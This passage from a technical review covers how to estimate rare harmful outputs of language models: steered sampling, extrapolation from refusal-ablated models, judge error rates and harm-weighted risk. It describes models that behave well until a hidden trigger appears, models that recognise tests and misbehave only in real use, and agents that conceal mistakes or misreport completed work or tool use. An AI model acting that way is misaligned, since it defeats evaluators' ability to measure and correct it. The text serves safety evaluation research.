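The approach looks less promising on a larger model. In three runs with Qwen3-8B, the squared error fell only 1.4-fold, partly because the original forecasts were already better. A second experiment used a program that steers through a small grid and must avoid traps. The new training improved forecasts about as much as direct training did (14-fold against 15-fold). It did better than direct training only after a further correction (52-fold against 26-fold).

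The training pool also contained the same type of optimised attack that appeared in the final test. The results therefore show that training can make a known but rare attack more predictable, but not that it helps with an attack nobody has thought of.

### Small changes of wording

A test set can miss risky queries even when it covers the right topics. Angell and colleagues tested 25 harmless rewordings of each request, and these changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude in other models as well as Phi-4. For the question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest rewording raised the estimate from $1.3\times10^{-7}$ to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and from $2.0\times10^{-4}$ to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. For Phi-4, asking how to "belittle" someone because of their gender, instead of how to make them feel inferior, raised the estimate from $5.0\times10^{-12}$ to $1.5\times10^{-3}$.

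The lowest and highest of these estimates may be unreliable, as discussed earlier. Even so, a benchmark with one wording per request provides little evidence about the risk of the request itself, and a forecast from it describes the wordings its writers happened to choose.

### Predicting one part of a query set from another

Angell and colleagues then asked whether risk estimates for some reworded queries could predict the worst risk among others. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

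$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1% of the test queries have a risk above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will also have a risk above 0.1. No test query exceeds a threshold set above the highest risk in the test, so the same calculation gives a chance of zero. To estimate the chance there, the tester needs a fitted tail such as the Gumbel line.

The test set contained a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries, and the deployment set contained the rest. Estimates from the test set were good predictions of the chance of exceeding various thresholds. An important improvement on the fixed-sentence experiments is that these estimates cover any answer the judge considers harmful.

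But the random split makes the test much easier than a real deployment. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a particular request land in the deployment set is about one in 7,500, so that set almost certainly contained no entirely new requests. It was also only 2.3 times larger than the test set. And the risks in both sets appear to have been estimated with the same steered sampling method. If that method misses some kind of harmful answer in both sets, the prediction will still look accurate.

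A harder test would keep all the rewordings of a request together and predict the risks of requests that the test set doesn't contain. Even that would leave out changes over time, which Jones and colleagues also didn't study. They note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They suggest building the test set from records of past queries or a small public trial, and updating the forecast during deployment.

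### Extrapolating from an unsafe model

The forecasts described so far extrapolate from few queries to many. Pernice and Aranguri instead hold the query fixed and extrapolate from an unsafe model to a safe one. In the mixture of models described earlier, $a=0$ gives the altered model, which no longer refuses, and $a=1$ gives the original. They look for the values of $a$ at which harmful answers are common enough to count.

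1. Start at $a=0.95$ and move towards the altered model in steps of 0.05. Sample ten answers at each step, and stop when at least half of them comply with the request.
2. Move back towards the original model, sampling between 13 and 100 answers at each step, until none of them comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to $a=1$.

A simple case shows why the line might be straight. Suppose compliance depends on a single token, and the altered model complies with probability 0.9 and the original with probability 0.001. Mixing the raw scores makes the logarithm of the *odds* of compliance change linearly with $a$. When compliance is rare, its odds and its probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the probability is nearly linear too. The mixture complies 8.7% of the time at $a=0.5$ and 0.97% at $a=0.75$. A line through the logarithms of these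 two rates predicts 0.11% for the original model, close to the true 0.1%. The line would bend where compliance is common, which is consistent with Pernice and Aranguri excluding rates of 50% or more.

Real answers contain many tokens, so the straight line remains an empirical finding. The claimed 30-fold saving applies to ranking requests by risk, not to the accuracy of the predicted rates.

Sampling errors also grow as the line is extended. Suppose 30 of 100 answers comply at $a=0.6$ and three of 100 at $a=0.7$. A line through these points predicts a rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ at $a=1$, but sampling error in the three compliant answers alone makes this prediction uncertain by about a factor of ten. Using more points and more answers reduces this error.

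If the trend isn't a straight line, sampling more answers won't necessarily correct the forecast. Unlike importance sampling, neither this extrapolation nor the Gumbel method is guaranteed to be unbiased or to approach the true risk as the sample grows. Suppose blunt harmful answers fall from 10% at $a=0.5$ to 1% at $a=0.6$, and keep falling at that rate to $10^{-6}$ in the original model, while harmful answers with a warning occur at a rate of $10^{-4}$ whatever the mixture. The tester sees almost none of the answers with a warning among the common blunt ones, so the extrapolation predicts a risk of about $10^{-6}$, when the true risk is about 100 times higher.

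## What does an estimated rate say about a model's risk?

An estimated rate describes how often a judge would flag a model's answers to particular queries. The danger to people also depends on whether the judge is right, which queries people send, and how much harm each failure does. Reweighting corrects for steering but doesn't account for these other factors.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

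Suppose the model's answers to a query are harmful with true probability $\theta$. The judge flags a share $r$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Even a perfect sampling method then estimates

$$Q=r\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta).$$

The table shows the effect for a true rate of $10^{-5}$ and a judge that catches every harmful answer. The last column is for a query that never gets a harmful answer.

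| False alarms per harmless answer | Estimate divided by true rate | Share of flagged answers that are harmful | Chance of a false alarm in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 101 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 11 | 9% | 63% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.1 | 91% | 1% |

A judge that is right 99.9% of the time therefore makes this behaviour look about a hundred times too common. Missed harms distort the estimate less. If the judge catches only 90% of harmful answers, its misses lower the estimate by 10%, however rare the behaviour is.

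The same arithmetic applies to the 10,000-answer test of StrongREJECT requests, in which the judge flagged at least one answer for 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, a rate of about $2\times10^{-5}$ per answer would be enough to produce this percentage. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 74.0%, it would take about $1.3\times10^{-4}$. False alarms at that rate can't explain all the flags, because the judge flagged several percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to some requests. But they could explain the flags on requests with only one or two flagged answers in 10,000.

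### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. Four open models wrote them in response to 100 harmful requests. Some requests were direct and others used jailbreak methods, one of which made up to 10,000 attempts per request. People rated 1,437 of the answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. If these counts are correct, nearly four in five of the judge's positives were false, and the paper has swapped its percentages, printing 78% beside the harmful count and 22% beside the harmless one. It also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which supports the counts.

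Angell and colleagues used the same judge but no jailbreaks, so their share of false alarms may be very different. But the method with up to 10,000 attempts resembles their test in that each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before correcting for the judge's false alarms and the lowest after.

Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset of these answers. They would do much better on ordinary output, because the StrongREJECT judge had already filtered out the obvious refusals. Still, the result suggests that a second judge won't remove most of the first one's false alarms. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. When all the others were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time.

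Studies of steered models have found errors in the same direction. *SARSteer* (2025), which steers audio-language models towards refusal, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 answers that people considered safe and missed three of the 186 they considered unsafe. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two human raters disagreed with the judge on five of 97 answers, and all five were false alarms by the judge. The judge also gave a 32.3% success rate to a random control that people found much less harmful. Disturbed text may therefore be harder to judge, though neither study tested this directly on the kind of steering used for rare-event estimates.

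The judge's mistakes about ordinary refusals can change a reweighted estimate a lot, because refusals have much larger weights than strange steered text. Mistakes about the steered text usually have little effect. To estimate the judge's error rates on the target model, a tester therefore has to weight the checked answers too.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that has the same problem. The system oversamples posts likely to break the rules, has a language model label them, and reweights the results to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. People check a random part of the same weighted sample to measure the labelling model's errors.

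### Re-checking the hits

A tester could try to correct for the judge's mistakes by solving the equation above for $\theta$:

$$\theta=\frac{Q-f}{r-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from medical screening, and it works poorly for rare events. With a true rate of $10^{-5}$ and a false-alarm rate $f$ of $10^{-3}$, a 1% relative error in $f$ is as large as the true rate. To measure $f$ that precisely, people would have to check about ten million harmless answers. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a classifier to find cases of fetal harm in police crash reports, calls the corrected count meaningless at a frequency of about one in a thousand unless the classifier almost never raises a false alarm.

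The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because $r-f$ is then small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a tester who measures the judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both.

Reading the flagged answers takes much less work. In this example, a million plain samples contain about 1,000 false alarms and ten harmful answers, so a person can remove the false alarms by reading about 1,010 answers. With steered samples, the tester can draw flagged answers at random, with probability proportional to their weights. If 30% of those drawn are harmful, multiplying the estimate by 0.3 corrects it. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimate changes suddenly, the company reruns the labelling and sends experts the flagged posts that affect the estimate most.

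Re-checking hits can't recover harmful answers that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If a judge caught the same share of individual harmful answers, 10,000 answers without a flag would only rule out a true risk above about $1.5\times10^{-3}$, five times the usual limit. If nobody has measured how much the judge misses, 10,000 answers without a flag set no limit on the risk.

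A steered model can supply harmful answers for measuring this, but the result may be too optimistic. Steering favours the most blatant examples of a behaviour, which are probably the easiest to catch.

### One average, several dangers

Even with a perfect judge, very different models can have the same average failure rate of one in a million. Suppose a tester draws queries at random from real use and collects a million answers. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

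| How the risk is spread | 1,000 queries, 1,000 answers each | A million queries, one answer each |
|---|---|---|
| Every query has a risk of $10^{-6}$ | 63% | 63% |
| One query in 1,000 has a risk of $10^{-3}$ | 47% | 63% |
| One query in a million always fails | 0.1% | 63% |

When all of a model's risk comes from a few queries, estimating each query's risk more accurately doesn't help if the test leaves those few out. The estimates for all 1,000 test queries can be exactly right, and the model will still fail in use.

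The dangers also differ for users. If every query has the same small risk, failures occur at random and an attacker has to try about a million times to cause one. If the model always fails on one query, the people who send it are harmed every time, and an attacker who discovers it can cause the failure at will. A developer who finds that query may be able to fix the problem directly, which is harder when the risk is spread over everything the model does.

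### Hidden triggers and recognised tests

Some models might behave well until a particular phrase, date or situation appears. On queries without the trigger, the risk is close to zero, so a correct estimate will be too. Steering may make the hidden behaviour appear, which shows that the model can produce it. But reweighting the samples then converts the behaviour's frequency under steering back to its frequency on the test query, where the trigger is absent.

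The Alignment Research Center describes two ways a behaviour that is very rare in training can become common later. An attacker may choose inputs that cause it, or the model may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In both cases, the test measured the behaviour's rate on a different mix of inputs from the one the model later receives.

The risk from a model that recognises tests is especially hard to estimate because the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognises 99.9% of test queries, but also mistakes 10% of real queries for tests. The rate of misbehaviour is then $10^{-5}$ in testing and 0.9% in real use, which is 900 times higher. Drawing more test samples makes the estimate of the test rate more precise but does not reduce this gap.

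This isn't purely hypothetical. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations on current models.

More realistic queries can reduce the problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. Their estimates of how often the new model suspected a test were much closer to the estimates for real use than those from traditional evaluations were. But this approach can't reveal the effect of a trigger absent from the old conversations.

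### Accident or suppressed behaviour

A harmful answer that appears once in 100,000 tries could be an accident of random sampling, or it could come from a behaviour that the model learned and that safety training made rare but did not remove.

Some rare outputs are clearly accidents. GPT-2 Small writes "ThumbnailImage" in about four of every billion short stories, and nobody would conclude that it has a hidden tendency to. Yang and colleagues study failures that random variation in a model's output can cause even when the prompt is harmless.

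But they also cite earlier work that found safety tuning can suppress unsafe behaviours rather than eliminate them. Steering supports this, since a chat model complies with many requests it normally refuses when its refusal direction is removed. Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. One harmless rewrite raised Phi-4's estimated risk from below one in a million to 19%. However, a behaviour that appears under steering may not be a tendency of the original model.

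Both explanations can be partly true. Chance may determine whether a model starts to comply, while its training determines what it writes next. Several comparisons could help to separate them:

- A tester could stop a harmful answer at various points and sample many new endings. If one unlikely word makes harm probable from then on, the model had a harmful continuation ready. If the answer needs a series of unlikely words, it looks more like an accident.
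- If the behaviour was common before safety training, suppression is the more natural explanation.
- An accident should have little connection with the situation. A suppressed behaviour might become more common in particular circumstances, for example when the model appears to be unmonitored.
- An agent that makes an accidental mistake might correct it when given the chance. One that conceals the mistake or builds on it gives more cause for concern.

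Neither Angell and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues try to separate the two explanations, and the estimated rate is the same under both. The difference matters when conditions change, because an accident with a probability of $10^{-5}$ will probably remain rare, but a suppressed behaviour could become common after a new system prompt or a little further training.

### From a rate to an amount of harm

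A judge's yes or no gives the same value to a rude remark and a deleted database. Importance sampling can estimate average harm instead, by replacing the verdict $h(y)$ with a harm score $s(y)$:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(y_i)\,s(y_i).$$

Suppose an insult counts as 1 unit of harm and occurs once in 1,000 answers, while a deleted database counts as a million units and occurs once in 100 million. The insults contribute 0.001 units per answer and the deletions contribute 0.01, although they are 100,000 times rarer. These harm scores are hard to choose, especially for irreversible harm.

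Risk also depends on the number of attempts. Someone who keeps repeating a request for dangerous instructions may need only one success, because they can keep and share the answer. Jailbreak programs usually search for new wordings and sample one answer from each. Angell and colleagues suggest that these programs could often succeed with fewer wordings by sampling each one repeatedly.

AI agents make many attempts even when nobody intends them to. If each step of a task has an independent one-in-a-million risk of a serious error, a run of 10,000 steps has a risk of about 1%. Real steps aren't independent, because one mistake may lead to others, or the agent may notice it and recover. A tester can't safely estimate the risk of a run by multiplying up the risk measured on isolated steps, so they should count failures over whole runs, although these are much harder to reweight because they are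 longer.

Many copies of a model may also fail at the same time. Suppose a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day. But if they all respond to the same rare event, such as a misleading notice on a popular website, none may fail for thousands of years and then all million may fail at once. The average rate is the same, but a developer could learn from single failures as they occur and might not be able to contain a million simultaneous ones.

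### Predicted rates and real use

Williams and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between rates predicted before release and rates in real use. They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Their forecast for each new model was the frequency of each kind of misbehaviour in its simulated replies. After release, they used the same judge to measure the frequency in real conversations.

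For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. It was right 92% of the time on the kinds of misbehaviour that also had a suitable test in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with its models. Those tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to fail, got the direction right only 54% of the time. Difficult prompts can be useful for finding failures but a poor guide to whether those failures will become more common.

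A much simpler forecast, that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It was more accurate mainly where rates had changed substantially.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model makes a superficial web search as if it were using a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. They calculate that if the simulation had been perfect, changes in what users asked would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

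As in the steering experiments, the same judge scored both sides of the comparison, so these results don't validate the judge. The conversations also exclude business accounts, file attachments and the coding agent Codex.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a version that outsiders could use, replacing the private conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting completed work. Old chat logs contain few examples of the long tasks that agents now do.

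Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge, as an outside tester would usually have to, increased the average error from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where the judge needs to know the model's reasoning, the error roughly tripled.

All these rates are high for rare-event estimation. A test of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of catching a behaviour only if its rate is at least about 0.003%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate could occur about 75,000 times daily. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for severe but very rare risks.

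Steered sampling could make it possible to measure lower rates. Angell and colleagues propose building a model of ordinary users' queries and estimating failure rates over those queries. A developer could also start from real conversations and use steered samples to estimate the risk of each one. This could measure rates far below 0.001% if the risk is spread across many conversations, but a sample of 100,000 conversations will almost certainly miss a risk concentrated in one conversation in ten million. Angell and colleagues haven't yet compared their estimates with rates in real use.

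### Using a rate in a release decision

Yang and colleagues say a failure rate can be used to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, what to fix before release, and where people need to supervise the model. For the first decision, a developer has to set a limit in advance. If it expects a billion messages a day and accepts one serious failure every ten days on average, the rate has to be below $10^{-10}$. That rate is far too low for a test of ordinary size to confirm, so the developer would have to rely on extrapolation or on safeguards outside the model.

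The same methods can test some of those safeguards. If the developer defines the event as a harmful answer that also gets past an output filter, the estimate shows how much the filter reduces the risk. This is safer than assuming that a filter that blocks 99% of typical harmful answers will also block 99% of unusual ones.

A high estimate gives the developer a strong reason to delay the release if people have read the hits that contribute most to it and agree that they are harmful. A low estimate is a weaker reason to go ahead, because the estimate could also be low if the samples under-cover the behaviour, the judge misses harm, or the test leaves out a trigger.

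Past errors can help a developer decide how much margin to leave between a forecast and a limit. Suppose the limit for calculator hacking had been ten cases per 100,000 replies. The forecast of 1.7 would have been about a sixth of the limit, but the real rate would have been more than three times the limit. A developer that publishes its forecasts and checks them after each release can learn how large such errors tend to be, at least for failures that happen often enough to be counted.
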